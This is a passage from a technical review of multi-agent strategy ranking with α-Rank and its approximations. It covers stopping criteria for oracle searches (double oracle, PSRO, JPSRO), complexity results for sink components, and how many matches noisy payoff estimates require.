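| 33.6 million | 6 × 10^−11 |

In any game with more than 110 joint strategies, this part of the gradient is below 0.01 before the first descent step. With more than about 5 million, it is below a billionth.

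The penalty terms prevent the program from stopping immediately. At equal shares, they add a gradient of length λ√n, which is 10 for n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1. But λ shrinks on a fixed schedule, regardless of the ranking. In the speed test on random matrices, Yang and colleagues reduced it by 10% per step. A program that never moved from equal shares would therefore pass the stopping test, because the whole gradient would fall below 0.01 after 66 reductions from a starting λ of 0.1, or 81 from 0.5.

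Yang and colleagues report time and memory for the random matrices, and their appendix adds the settings. They give no measure of accuracy, such as the distance to the exact stationary distribution. The reported thousandfold speedup therefore doesn't establish that α^α-Rank finds the same ranking faster, because the two methods may not have reached similar accuracy.

The matrices may also make the problem too easy. If their entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the true shares at n = 10,000 typically differ from 1/n by only about 0.6%. Equal shares are then nearly correct, even though they don't rank the strategies. A better test would use chains from games with several sinks, where equal shares are badly wrong.

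An experimenter could replace the gradient with R, which doesn't automatically shrink as the game grows. Computing R takes one pass through all the non-zero step probabilities. For 3,125 joint strategies with 21 non-zero entries each, that is 65,625 multiplications. However, computing R requires the payoff of every joint strategy in the restricted game, including those the sampled descent would not have played.

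### Running out of steps

The descent also ends if it reaches its maximum number of steps, and the penalty λ may still be large by then. In the highway experiment without oracles, λ is about 0.07 after all 2,000 steps.

With n = 3,125 joint strategies, the squared differences contribute at most 1/n², or about 10^−7, to the objective at equal shares, so the descent can gain no more than that by finding the true distribution. The penalty rises as the shares become less equal, and at λ = 0.07 it soon outweighs this gain. At the minimum, no share can be more than about 11% above the average. The minimum could still rank the joint strategy of five rational drivers first, but with only about 0.035% of the mass, even if its true share were close to 100%. The penalty becomes harmless only when λ is well below 1/n², which would take more than 15,000 steps if λ kept falling at the same rate.

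The convergence theorem in Yang and colleagues' preprint has a similar requirement. It bounds the average squared residual after t steps by a constant times

λ + 1/√t + n²/(γ^t λ),

where γ is the factor by which λ shrinks at each step. For the highway settings and 2,000 steps, the last term is about 2.6 million, while a squared residual can never exceed 2.5. Unless the unstated constant is tiny, the theorem therefore has no force for a run of this length.

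The preprint also concludes that about 1/ε² steps are enough for a residual of ε, but the theorem bounds the square of the residual. When λ is about ε and the last term is negligible, 1/ε² steps give a squared residual of about ε, and so a residual of about √ε. Ignoring constants, a residual of 0.01 would take about 10^8 steps instead of 10^4. Converting the residual to an error in the ranking still requires the condition number.

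### Stopping the oracle loop

The oracle test reads payoffs directly, so even when the descent is inaccurate, it can show that a joint strategy is a sink component by itself. This is true if each player's strategy is strictly better than all of that player's alternatives while the others' strategies stay fixed, because then no arrow leaves the joint strategy in the full response graph. Confirming this for five players with 30 policies each takes 146 entries of the payoff table. The test doesn't determine how much time the walk spends in this sink, because other sinks may exist.

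The result is weaker if the top-ranked joint strategy belongs to a cycle. The loop scans replies only to that joint strategy, but excluded strategies may be better replies to other members of the cycle. To confirm that the whole cycle is a sink of the full game, the experimenter would have to scan the replies to every member. If the cycle includes all 243 joint strategies in a restricted game with three policies per player, this means evaluating 10,935 entries outside the restricted game, which is far more than a single scan but less than 0.05% of the full table.

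Errors in the descent also affect which best responses the oracles compute. If the shares are nearly equal because λ is still large, a little sampling noise can rank the wrong joint strategy first. The oracles then add best responses to that joint strategy, and the loop may stop there.

In the worst case, the loop stops only after adding every strategy. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it then solves the full game, so the oracles save no work. They may even add work, since each round solves its restricted game again, starting from equal shares. If five players each add one policy per round until each has all 30, the restricted games contain 134 million joint strategies in total, 5.5 times as many as the full game.

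### How much restarts prove

A limit on restarts caps the computation a search uses, and its effect on accuracy depends on what fraction of starting points lead to the right answer. If one random start in a hundred does, 20 independent restarts all miss it with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. A 95% chance of finding it at least once requires 299 restarts. In practice, nobody knows this fraction in advance.

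Agreement between runs gives only limited reassurance. If 30 independent runs all return the same joint strategy, the experimenter can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of starts lead elsewhere, but some of those starts may lead to the true top-ranked joint strategy. If the runs return different joint strategies, the experimenter can put all the strategies found into one restricted game and rank them together, because shares from different restricted games are not comparable.

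### Is finding the top rank NP-hard?

A reliable stopping test would have to recognise the top-ranked joint strategy. Yang and colleagues based their NP-hardness conjecture on the belief that recognising it takes exponential time.

If it does, the problem lies outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. NP-hardness is a different property. Proving it requires a reduction, a method that turns any problem in NP into the ranking problem. The game built from a logical formula provides one when a short program computes the payoffs.

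If the experimenter has only a simulator, we can prove a limit on early stopping without any assumption about NP. Suppose all players receive the same payoff, which is 1 for one joint strategy and 0 for all the others. α-Rank puts that joint strategy first at every positive α, but reading the 0 entries gives no clue to its location. With 25 players and two strategies each, a search reads about 16.8 million entries on average before finding it. A method that stops sooner can be right about some classes of games, but not all.

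### The complexity of sink components

How hard it is to compute sink components, which some papers call sink equilibria, depends on the form of the input. Many results on this question concern PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete.

| Input | Task | Known difficulty |
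|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | find all sink components | time nearly proportional to the size of the table |
| Full payoff table | compute α-Rank's shares | time at most cubic in the number of joint strategies |
| Payoffs that depend on a few neighbouring players | find the sink components | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact rules for certain congestion, market and other games | decide whether a joint strategy is in a sink | PSPACE-complete |
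| Short program for the payoffs | find the top-ranked joint strategy | NP-hard |

The cubic limit is from Omidshafiei and colleagues. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) proves the results for the full table and for graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou had already shown that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a joint strategy of a graphical game lies in a sink. *On the complexity of Nash dynamics and Sink Equilibria* (2009) extended this to several other classes of games, including some congestion games, where players choose among shared resources such as roads. The 2009 paper's graph lets players switch only to best responses, while α-Rank's walk may follow any improvement, so the two graphs can have different sinks.

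These results concern membership in a sink, so they don't directly show how hard it is to find the top-ranked joint strategy. They also describe the worst case. The 25 magnetic spins form a graphical game, because each spin interacts only with its neighbours, but this game is not a hard one. Every flip that raises a spin's payoff also raises Φ, so improvements cannot form a cycle. Apart from ties, a joint strategy is a sink exactly when none of its 25 possible flips is an improvement.

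With a full table, a program can sort each player's payoffs for each choice by the others, then draw arrows only from each strategy to the next better one instead of comparing every pair. These arrows lead to the same joint strategies as the full response graph. For five players with 30 policies each, this reduces the number of arrows from 1.8 billion to about 117 million.

The same method works on a restricted game once the experimenter has played all its matches. With ten policies for each of five players, the program needs only 450,000 arrows to find every sink component exactly, and it uses no penalty or gradient threshold. If there is more than one sink, the program must still calculate how the walk divides its time among them, which again depends on the tiny escape probabilities.

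## Can restricting the strategies hide the ones that should rank first?

Even an exact calculation of a restricted game's sink components ranks only the strategies the search has added. In a two-player zero-sum game, the gap limits how much the missing strategies could matter. With more players or general-sum payoffs, a search can pass its stopping test while the restricted game still lacks the joint strategy that should rank first.

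### What a stop proves in general games

Double oracle works for any number of players if the experimenter can find an equilibrium of each restricted game. The search stops when no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, and *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) proves that the restricted game's equilibrium is then an ε-equilibrium of the full game.

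The two-player zero-sum test proves more, because all equilibria of such a game have the same value. In other games, equilibria can have different values, so L and U may have no single value to enclose. Combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also may not give an equilibrium.

Suppose two players choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If the search starts with only A for both players, A earns 1 against A and B earns 0, so both oracles return A. The exploitability is zero, and the search stops at an exact equilibrium without adding B.

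The search has evaluated three of the four entries in the payoff table. The remaining entry, (B, B), could give each player a payoff of a million without changing the search's result. In the zero-sum game of rock, paper, scissors and two weak strategies, no payoffs in the unevaluated entries could have changed the game's value.

α-Rank would put (B, B) first. The players receive the same payoff u, so the walk spends time at each joint strategy in proportion to e^((m−1)αu). With m = 50 and α = 0.1, (B, B) has 99% of the time and (A, A) less than 1%. A restricted game that contains only A gives (A, A) 100%.

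Bighashdel and colleagues describe this problem as overfitting to one equilibrium. They suggest computing every equilibrium of the restricted game and finding a best response to each, which uses more of the information the search has collected. This doesn't help here, because the restricted game has only one equilibrium and the best response to it is A.

The players could leave (A, A) by changing together, but the stopping test doesn't cover joint changes. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) compares solutions with similar exploitability and finds that the ones from standard methods are more fragile when several players deviate at once. In one of its experiments, allowing an exploitability of 0.1 instead of zero raised the players' total payoff from 0.4 to 1.0. However, testing for joint changes takes a lot of computation. For one joint strategy of five players with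 30 policies each, there are 145 changes by one player, 8,410 by two and 243,890 by three.

Another approach is to skew the choice of new strategies towards solutions in which the players earn more in total, as Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) do in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. This changes which equilibrium the search is likely to find, but not what can be concluded when the search stops.

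Measuring the quality of the whole restricted set doesn't solve the problem either. For example, population exploitability is the lowest exploitability in the full game that any mixture of the admitted strategies achieves, and it is zero for the set that contains only A. Zhang and colleagues use it to select new strategies in two-player zero-sum games. They note that it is harder to compute in many-player general-sum games and leave the extension to those games open.

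### A strategy that beats all the others and never enters

The coordination game has two separate sinks, and the search stops in the wrong one. A search that uses α-Rank can also stop outside every sink. Muller and colleagues studied policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which generalise double oracle by letting any rule, called the meta-solver, choose the mixture that the oracles respond to. They proposed α-Rank as the meta-solver to avoid having to choose among several equilibria.

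Muller and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a symmetric two-player zero-sum game with five strategies. The table gives the row player's payoffs, with 10 for the large number in their example and 0.1 for the small one.

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
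| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats each of the other strategies by a narrow margin. In the response graph, arrows run from A, B, C and D to X and none lead back, so X is the only sink. At large enough α, it has practically all the mass. X is also the only equilibrium strategy.

The search below starts with C and uses α-Rank with infinite α as its meta-solver. In each round, the oracle adds the strategy that earns the most against the α-Rank distribution.

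| Round | Restricted set | α-Rank distribution | Best response | Payoff of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C 100% | D | 10 |
| 2 | C, D | D 100% | A | 10 |
| 3 | A, C, D | A 100% | B | 10 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | B 40%, A 30%, C 20%, D 10% | C | 38.7 |

In round four, C earns 38.7 on average because it wins 100 points against B, while X earns only 0.1. C is already in the restricted set, so the search stops and ranks B first. Muller and colleagues give the last distribution as one third each for A and B and one sixth each for C and D. This omits the walk's step from D to B, but the search stops at the same point. They also show that the search misses X when each player has a separate restricted set.

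At large α, α-Rank depends only on which strategies beat which, while the oracle's best response maximises points. An ordinary double oracle search goes through the same first three rounds, but in round four it computes a best response to the equilibrium of the restricted game. That equilibrium plays A 90.1% of the time, B 0.9% and C 9.0%. Against it, A, B and C earn 0, D earns −8.1 and X earns 0.1, so the oracle returns X.

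### What restarts achieve

α^α-Rank's oracle loop also misses X unless X is in its initial sample. The loop responds to the top-ranked joint strategy alone, which in this game is a pair of single strategies. The best reply to A is B, the best reply to B is C, the best reply to C is D, and the best reply to D is A. X is a best reply only to itself.

Yang and colleagues rely on restarts to overcome bad starts, and suggest that the randomness of their sampled descent may keep the search from getting trapped in a restricted game. In this example, randomness can only change which of A, B, C and D the oracles reply to, and they never reply with X.

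Suppose each run starts with one strategy, drawn at random and shared by both players. Each run then has a 20% chance of starting with X, and there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs does. If the players draw separately, only one of them needs to draw X, because the other's best reply to X is X. The chance is then 36% for one run and 99% for ten.

These chances fall as the pool grows. The table assumes that there is still only one X, and that X is never a best reply to any of the other strategies.

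| Strategies in the pool | One run, shared draw | Ten runs, shared draw | One run, separate draws | Ten runs, separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 89% | 36% | 99% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 29% | 6.6% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 2% |

With 1,000 strategies, it takes 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of including X if the draw is shared, or 1,498 if the draws are separate. Each run could start with more strategies, but this would make its restricted game larger.

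Drawing X also does not help if the program then selects another run's result. Comparing the runs by payoff would not work here, because both players earn 0 when both play X, while C earns 100 against B. Ranking the strategies from all the runs together does work, because X then ranks first if any run found it.

Bad starts become more common as players are added if a good outcome requires several players to change strategy at once. Suppose N players each choose A or B and all receive the same payoff. That payoff is 2 if everyone plays B. Otherwise it equals the share of players who play A, so it is 1 if everyone plays A. α-Rank puts "everyone plays B" first at every positive α, because the ranking follows the common payoff.

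A player gains by playing B only if all the others play B. If two or more players start with A, every player's best reply is A. Those who started with A never add B, and the search stops at "everyone plays A". It finds the better outcome only if at most one player starts with A, which happens with probability (N + 1)/2^N.

| Players | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds | Runs for a 95% chance |
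|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 5 | 19% | 87% | 15 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% | 278 |
| 25 | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.0008% | 3.9 million |

Each player has only two strategies in this game, so the decline comes entirely from the number of players.

### Counting opponents beaten

Muller and colleagues change the oracle to match the ranking. Their preference-based best response is the strategy that beats the largest share of the α-Rank distribution, however large or small the wins are. For two players who share one restricted set, the score of a strategy σ is

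Σ_i π_i · 1[σ beats s_i],

where π_i is the α-Rank share of strategy s_i, and the bracket counts 1 if σ beats s_i and 0 otherwise. At infinite α, the score is proportional to the chance that the walk's next step would lead to σ if σ were in the restricted game.

In round four of the five-strategy game, the two criteria give different answers:

| Strategy | α-Rank share | Average payoff | Opponents beaten | Preference score |
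|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | −2.8 | C, D | 0.3 |
| B | 40% | −16.9 | A, D | 0.4 |
| C | 20% | 38.7 | B | 0.4 |
| D | 10% | −1.4 | C | 0.2 |
| X | 0 | 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 1 |

X has the highest score, so the oracle adds it. This happens by round four at the latest, but could happen as early as round one, when A, D and X all beat C and tie at a score of 1.

If each player has a separate set of strategies, the oracle scores a player's strategy by how often it would improve on what that player does in the current joint strategy. It scores strategies separately for each sink component of the restricted game and returns one new strategy per player per sink, so a round with five players and four sinks can add up to 20 strategies.

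Ordinary best responses are sufficient in some games. Muller and colleagues prove that if payoffs are only 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and both players share one restricted set, any best response is also a preference-based best response. The result doesn't extend to a table of win rates. Suppose policy P wins 55% of its games against each of two equally common opponents, while policy Q wins 90% against one and 40% against the other. Q is the ordinary best response because it has the higher average, 65%. P is the preference-based best response because it wins more than half its games against both opponents, while Q does so against only one.

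### Four propositions

Muller and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a search can succeed. It converges fully to a sink component if its final restricted set contains the whole component, and partially if the set contains only a smaller cycle within it. They prove four results about PSRO with α-Rank and preference-based best responses:

1. If the restricted set ever contains a member of a sink component, the search converges at least partially to that component.
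2. If the oracle may return only new strategies with a score above zero, the search converges fully to at least one sink component.
3. In two-player symmetric games with one shared set, the search converges at least partially to the game's only sink component.
4. In games with separate sets, there are cases where the search does not converge even partially to any sink component, unless the oracle has to return new strategies.

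The third result follows from comparing scores. Barring ties, every pair of strategies in such a game has a winner, so the response graph has a single sink. Any member of the sink beats everything outside it, so if the restricted set contains no member of the sink, every member scores 1. No strategy in the restricted set scores 1, because a strategy with a positive share cannot beat itself, and a strategy with no share loses to those with a positive share. The oracle must therefore add a member of the sink before the search can stop.

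Partial convergence can still give the wrong ranking. If we remove X from the five-strategy game, the other four form the sink, with B at 40%, A at 30%, C at 20% and D at 10%. Suppose a search starts with C, then adds A and B. These three beat one another in a cycle, so each has a share of one third, and all four strategies, including D, have a score of one third. If the oracle breaks the tie in favour of a strategy already in the search, the search stops with a three-way tie, although B should be first.

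The rule in the second proposition, which Muller and colleagues call novelty-bound, prevents this. D is new and has a positive score, so the search adds it and the ranking is correct. When any search using this rule stops, no player can improve on a joint strategy in a sink component of the restricted game by switching to a strategy outside the restricted set. No arrow of the full response graph therefore leaves that component, so it is a sink component of the full game too.

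The fourth proposition uses a game with three players, who have three strategies each. The game's only sink is a joint strategy in which players 1 and 3 both use their third strategy. At one point in the search, player 1's third strategy would improve on some of the current joint strategies, but player 1's second strategy, which is already in the set, would improve on more of them. The oracle returns the second strategy, the restricted set doesn't change, and the search stops. Under the novelty rule, player 1 must take the third strategy, so the search can reach the sink.

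The novelty rule makes the restricted game larger. Any strategy that beats at least one member of a restricted sink eventually enters, so the restricted set grows until it contains a complete sink component. If coin tosses decided the winner of each pairing among 30 strategies, the sink would contain all 30 in all but about one in nine million games, and the search would then save nothing. Sinks are smaller in games where some strategies are clearly better than others, but the experimenter doesn't know their size in advance.

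The second proposition also guarantees only that the search finds one sink component, which may not be the one with the most mass. In the coordination game with payoffs of 1 and 2, (A, A) is a sink by itself. B scores zero against A, so even the novelty-bound oracle returns nothing and the search stops at (A, A). Restarts are still necessary in games with several sinks.

### Random games and poker

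Muller and colleagues compared the two oracles on random general-sum games with two to five players. The largest games had five players with 30 strategies each. Each strategy had a random level of skill, and a player's payoff was their strategy's skill minus the average skill of the other players' strategies, plus a random term that could create cycles. They report a million games for each size and ten searches per game, each from a random starting point.

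One set of experiments measured what share of the joint strategies in the restricted game's sinks also belonged to sinks of the full game. The share was usually above 95% or below 5%, so most searches either found a sink or missed it almost entirely. Preference-based best responses did better than ordinary ones at every game size tested.

This measure doesn't distinguish a sink with most of the mass from one with very little. Computing it also requires the sinks of the full game, so an experimenter could not use it as a stopping test. The random games are generated from a formula and may be easier or harder than games between trained policies, whose skills and cycles come from training.

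In poker, ordinary best responses worked well with α-Rank. Muller and colleagues tested them on Kuhn poker, a very small game with one more card than players, and on the larger Leduc poker. In two-player Kuhn poker, exploitability fell towards zero about as quickly when the meta-solver was α-Rank as when it was an exact equilibrium. In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank reduced exploitability faster than the other meta-solvers they tried. So a search doesn't always fail as it does in the five-strategy game. But low exploitability doesn't prove that the restricted set contains the strategies α-Rank would rank first in the full game.

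### Correlated equilibria as the meta-solver

Another repair, from *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021), keeps ordinary best responses but replaces α-Rank with correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device draws a joint strategy from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only that player's part, and no player gains by doing something else after hearing this recommendation. Deviation ratings use coarse correlated equilibria, which rule out only gains from committing to a strategy before hearing the recommendation.

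Two cars at a junction show how a correlated equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium. Each driver can go or wait, and a crash is ten times as bad as crossing is good. In the Nash equilibrium where the drivers randomise independently, each goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time and they crash about once in 121 meetings. A traffic light that flips a coin to choose who goes gives a correlated equilibrium, under which one driver always crosses and they never crash.

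Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium always exists. A linear program can find one in time polynomial in the size of the restricted payoff table, for any number of players. When there is more than one, Marris and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. This choice is always unique and spreads the probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow.

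Their algorithm, JPSRO (joint policy-space response oracles), repeats these steps:

1. Play all the missing matches in the restricted game.
2. Compute a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. Find each player's best responses among all strategies. The coarse version computes one per player, against what the others do on average. The other version computes one for each recommendation that the player may receive.
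4. Stop if no best response gains anything. Otherwise add the best responses.

Marris and colleagues prove that the coarse version ends at a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, and the other version at a correlated equilibrium. As in the proof for double oracle, any response that improves a player's payoff must be a new strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many to add. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in the size of the game's description, although Marris and colleagues report much faster convergence in practice.

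JPSRO finds X in the five-strategy game. No strategy already in the set can earn more than 0 against a restricted equilibrium, but X earns 0.1 against any mixture of the other four. If the search hasn't added X earlier, it must add it once A, B, C and D are all in the set.

In the coordination game, a JPSRO search that starts at A still stops there, because (A, A) is a correlated equilibrium of the full game. Marris and colleagues note that an equilibrium need not have a high value, and they measure the players' payoffs separately. They also warn that a search may stall in a local equilibrium, and advise choosing at random among the equilibria with the highest total payoff. That advice doesn't help here, because a restricted game that contains only A has only one equilibrium.

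In the JPSRO experiments, the search still reached good outcomes. In Trade Comm, two players with a common payoff must find a compatible trade, and a search can easily settle on a poor convention. Every meta-solver that computed an exact coarse correlated equilibrium reached the best possible total payoff, while the older ones, including α-Rank, did poorly on the game. JPSRO also found the best total in Sheriff, a bargaining game between a smuggler and an inspector. In three-player Kuhn poker, several meta-solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. All these games were small enough to compute payoffs and best responses exactly, and each run lasted at most six hours.

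JPSRO doesn't guarantee that the restricted set contains the strategies that matter for α-Rank. Muller and colleagues give a zero-sum game in which player 1 has strategies A, B and X, and player 2 has only A and B. When player 1 plays A or B, they lose 1 if player 2 chooses the same strategy and win 1 otherwise. When player 1 plays X, they lose 0.1 against A and 0.05 against B.

If the search starts with A and B, its equilibrium is an even mixture for both players, with a value of 0. X earns −0.075 against this mixture, so neither double oracle nor JPSRO adds it, and both have correctly solved the game. Without X, α-Rank gives the four joint strategies 25% each. In the full game, the walk sometimes moves to X, because a loss of 0.1 is better than a loss of 1:

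| Player 1 | Player 2 | Share without X | Share in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 25% | 29% |
| A | B | 25% | 21% |
| X | A | not in the game | 18% |
| B | B | 25% | 14% |
| A | A | 25% | 11% |
| X | B | not in the game | 7% |

The walk spends 25% of its time on joint strategies that include X. These strategies also break the tie in favor of (B, A), because the walk moves from (X, A) only to (B, A).

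## How many matches are needed when results are noisy?

A search can read every entry it needs and still return the wrong ranking, because each entry is an average over a limited number of matches. In the three-bidder auction, each bidder earned 36.8 when all three used 0.5, and a bidder who switched to 0.3 earned 36.9. Suppose these are the true payoffs and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20. An average over 10,000 runs then has a standard error of 0.2, so noise reverses the order of the two payoffs more than a third of the time. When it does, the joint strategy in which all three use 0.5 can look like an equilibrium even though it isn't one.

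Wellman and colleagues measured how often such spurious equilibria appear. They generated 100 random versions of a similar auction and tested all 27 joint strategies in each. With 100 samples per joint strategy, many joint strategies appeared to be approximate equilibria but were not. The number of these errors fell steadily as the sample size rose to 1,000.

### A bound for α-Rank at infinite α

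When α is infinite, the random walk depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. Rowland and colleagues use this to bound the number of matches needed. The bound depends on the number of joint strategies |S|, the number of players N, the payoff limits −M and M, and a gap Δ. They assume that a player's payoff changes by at least Δ whenever that player alone switches strategy. If every average in the payoff table is within Δ/2 of the true payoff, then every comparison is correct, and so is the ranking.

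Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits how often an average strays that far. After T independent matches, the probability that a given average is off by Δ/2 or more is at most 2e^(−TΔ²/(8M²)). The table holds |S|N averages, so the probability that at least one of them is off is at most |S|N times as large. It stays below δ if

T > 8M² ln(2|S|N/δ) / Δ².

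For three players with three strategies each, M = 1, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(3,240), or 8.08. Each joint strategy needs about 6,500 matches, and all 27 together need about 175,000. The table gives the same calculation for larger games.

| Players | Strategies each | Joint strategies | Matches per joint strategy | Matches in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 6,500 | 175,000 |
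| 5 | 3 | 243 | 8,600 | 2.1 million |
| 5 | 30 | 24.3 million | 17,800 | 434 billion |
| 25 | 2 | 33.6 million | 19,400 | 651 billion |

The last game has more than a million times as many joint strategies as the first, but it needs only three times as many matches per joint strategy, because |S| appears inside a logarithm. Restricting the strategies therefore saves matches almost entirely because fewer joint strategies are played. Suppose a search over five players with 30 policies each ends with three policies per player. It has played the 243 joint strategies of the restricted game and perhaps another 135 in its last scan. At 17,800 matches each, that is 6.7 million matches, which would take 78 days at one second per match, compared with almost 14,000 years for the full table.

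This calculation uses the full game's 17,800 matches because the search chooses which entries to play after seeing earlier results. That number covers every average the search could have needed, so the guarantee holds whichever entries it chooses. If the experimenter had picked the 243 joint strategies in advance, 8,600 matches would have been enough.

Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on the number of matches by 100, and one close comparison anywhere in the table makes Δ small. Snapshots from a single training run are likely to include such near-ties. Rowland and colleagues exclude exact ties because no adaptive method can be sure of resolving them in finite time.

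### The bound at finite α

At finite α, the size of each payoff difference matters too, and the walk's shares can depend on extremely unlikely steps. Rowland and colleagues prove that every share is within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

T > 648 M² ln(2|S|N/δ) L² C² / (ε² g²).

Here L = 2αe^(2αM) limits how fast the step probabilities change with the payoffs. The factor g is the smallest possible probability of a step between neighbouring joint strategies, which is the chance that a newcomer earning 2M less takes over. C is the sum of (|S| choose n) · n^|S| over n from 1 to |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of joint strategies.

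Even for two players with two strategies each, C is 4 + 96 + 324 = 424. With M = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and populations of 50, the bound is about 10^20 matches per joint strategy at α = 0.1 and about 10^99 at α = 1. For 27 joint strategies, C is about 7 × 10^41, and the formula for the bound contains C².

These numbers are impractical for experiments and are a poor guide to how many matches are actually needed. Rowland and colleagues found that about 1,000 matches per joint strategy gave reasonably accurate finite-α rankings in a soccer game with ten agents and a poker game with 27 joint strategies. The number needed rose with α, as the bound predicts.

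### Sampling until the intervals separate

ResponseGraphUCB, an algorithm by Rowland and colleagues, does not require the experimenter to know Δ. It starts with a list of every comparison that α-Rank at infinite α needs, each between two joint strategies that differ in one player's choice. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a joint strategy that appears in an unresolved comparison, and play one match.
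2. Update the average payoffs and their confidence intervals.
3. Remove a comparison from the list once its two intervals no longer overlap.

It stops when the list is empty. With suitable confidence levels, the whole response graph is then correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

The algorithm saves matches on comparisons with large gaps. In the game with 27 joint strategies, the formula above gives about 65 matches for a gap of 1, 260 for a gap of 0.5 and 6,500 for a gap of 0.1, ignoring the extra margin needed for checking the intervals repeatedly. But each joint strategy takes part in six comparisons, and the algorithm must keep playing it until the one with the smallest gap is settled.

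Rowland and colleagues tested several versions on random two-player games whose win rates they kept away from 50%. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are designed for win-loss data, needed fewer matches than Hoeffding intervals. A relaxed form of the Clopper-Pearson intervals needed roughly a tenth as many matches as the other versions, while the number of wrong arrows stayed reasonably low. The poker results were similar.

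The soccer game has 100 pairings and 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions used the whole budget of 100,000 matches. An even split would give each pairing 1,000 matches. By Hoeffding's inequality, that is enough to estimate all 100 win rates to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, but many comparisons would remain unsettled. Requiring more confidence even made the response graph worse. Three of the versions finished one comparison before starting the next, so at strict settings they used most of the budget on a few pairings and collected little data on the rest.

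An experimenter who runs out of matches can still use the intervals to calculate limits on each joint strategy's share in the ranking. The share is one divided by the average time the walk takes to return to that joint strategy. Rowland and colleagues show that standard methods for shortest-path problems can find the response graphs, among those the intervals allow, that make this time as short and as long as possible. The shortest and longest times give the upper and lower limits on the share.

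### Choosing matches by their effect on the ranking

ResponseGraphUCB is designed to resolve every comparison, including those that have no effect on the ranking. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) illustrates this with two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents win every game against the bad ones, and the second good agent wins 55% of its games against the first. α-Rank at infinite α puts all the mass on the second good agent, whatever the order of the two bad agents. The bad agents are exactly equal, so no number of matches will separate them, but ResponseGraphUCB still uses a substantial share of its matches on them.

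Rashid and colleagues maintain a probability distribution over payoff tables, and therefore over rankings. For each entry in the table, their algorithm simulates possible results of another match and calculates how much each would reduce the uncertainty about the ranking. It then plays the match with the largest expected reduction. In the example, it mostly plays the two good agents against each other.

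With four agents, the final accuracy was only slightly better than ResponseGraphUCB's. With three good agents and five bad ones, the advantage was clear, although one of the two ways of estimating uncertainty performed poorly. The advantage grew when the researchers told both algorithms that two agents' win rates against each other add up to 1 and that many entries are equal.

This criterion requires a lot of computation. With four agents, choosing one entry takes 16 × 10 × 500 = 80,000 α-Rank calculations. At the same settings, the highway game with 3,125 joint strategies would need 15.6 million, each on a much larger chain. This is worthwhile only if each match takes a great deal of time or computation. The theoretical result for the criterion applies to a version that plans all its matches in advance, not to the one-step rule that Rashid and colleagues ran.

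They also point out that α^α-Rank assumes queries take little compute and have no noise. With the 200 test drives per joint strategy in Yang and colleagues' highway game, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that all 15,625 averages are off by at most about 18% of the payoff range. This may be enough to rank five rational drivers above drivers who seek crashes, but it wouldn't reliably separate five good policies.

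A simpler ranking, such as one of individual agents, may need fewer samples. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) let algorithms choose which two agents to test next and on which task, and measured the average ranking error as testing went on. Elo was consistently reliable, despite its known failures in theory. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which fits ratings to disagree as little as possible with the observed orderings, did about as well on synthetic data and significantly better on Atari data. These experiments produced one ranking of individual agents, so the result doesn't carry over to ranking joint strategies.

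### Equilibria of an estimated game

Equilibria tolerate noise better than α-Rank does at infinite α. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, call an estimated game a uniform ε-approximation if every payoff in it is within ε of the true payoff. In an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain by switching strategies under the estimated payoffs. In the true game, the alternative strategy may be worth up to ε more than its estimate and the current strategy up to ε less, so switching can gain at most 2ε.

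By the same argument, every true equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game. A list of all the 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game therefore includes every true equilibrium, and everything on the list is at worst a 4ε-equilibrium of the true game. This holds for any number of players and for general-sum games.

If payoffs span a range c and the table holds |I| of them, T matches per joint strategy give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

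ε = c √(ln(2|I|/δ) / (2T)).

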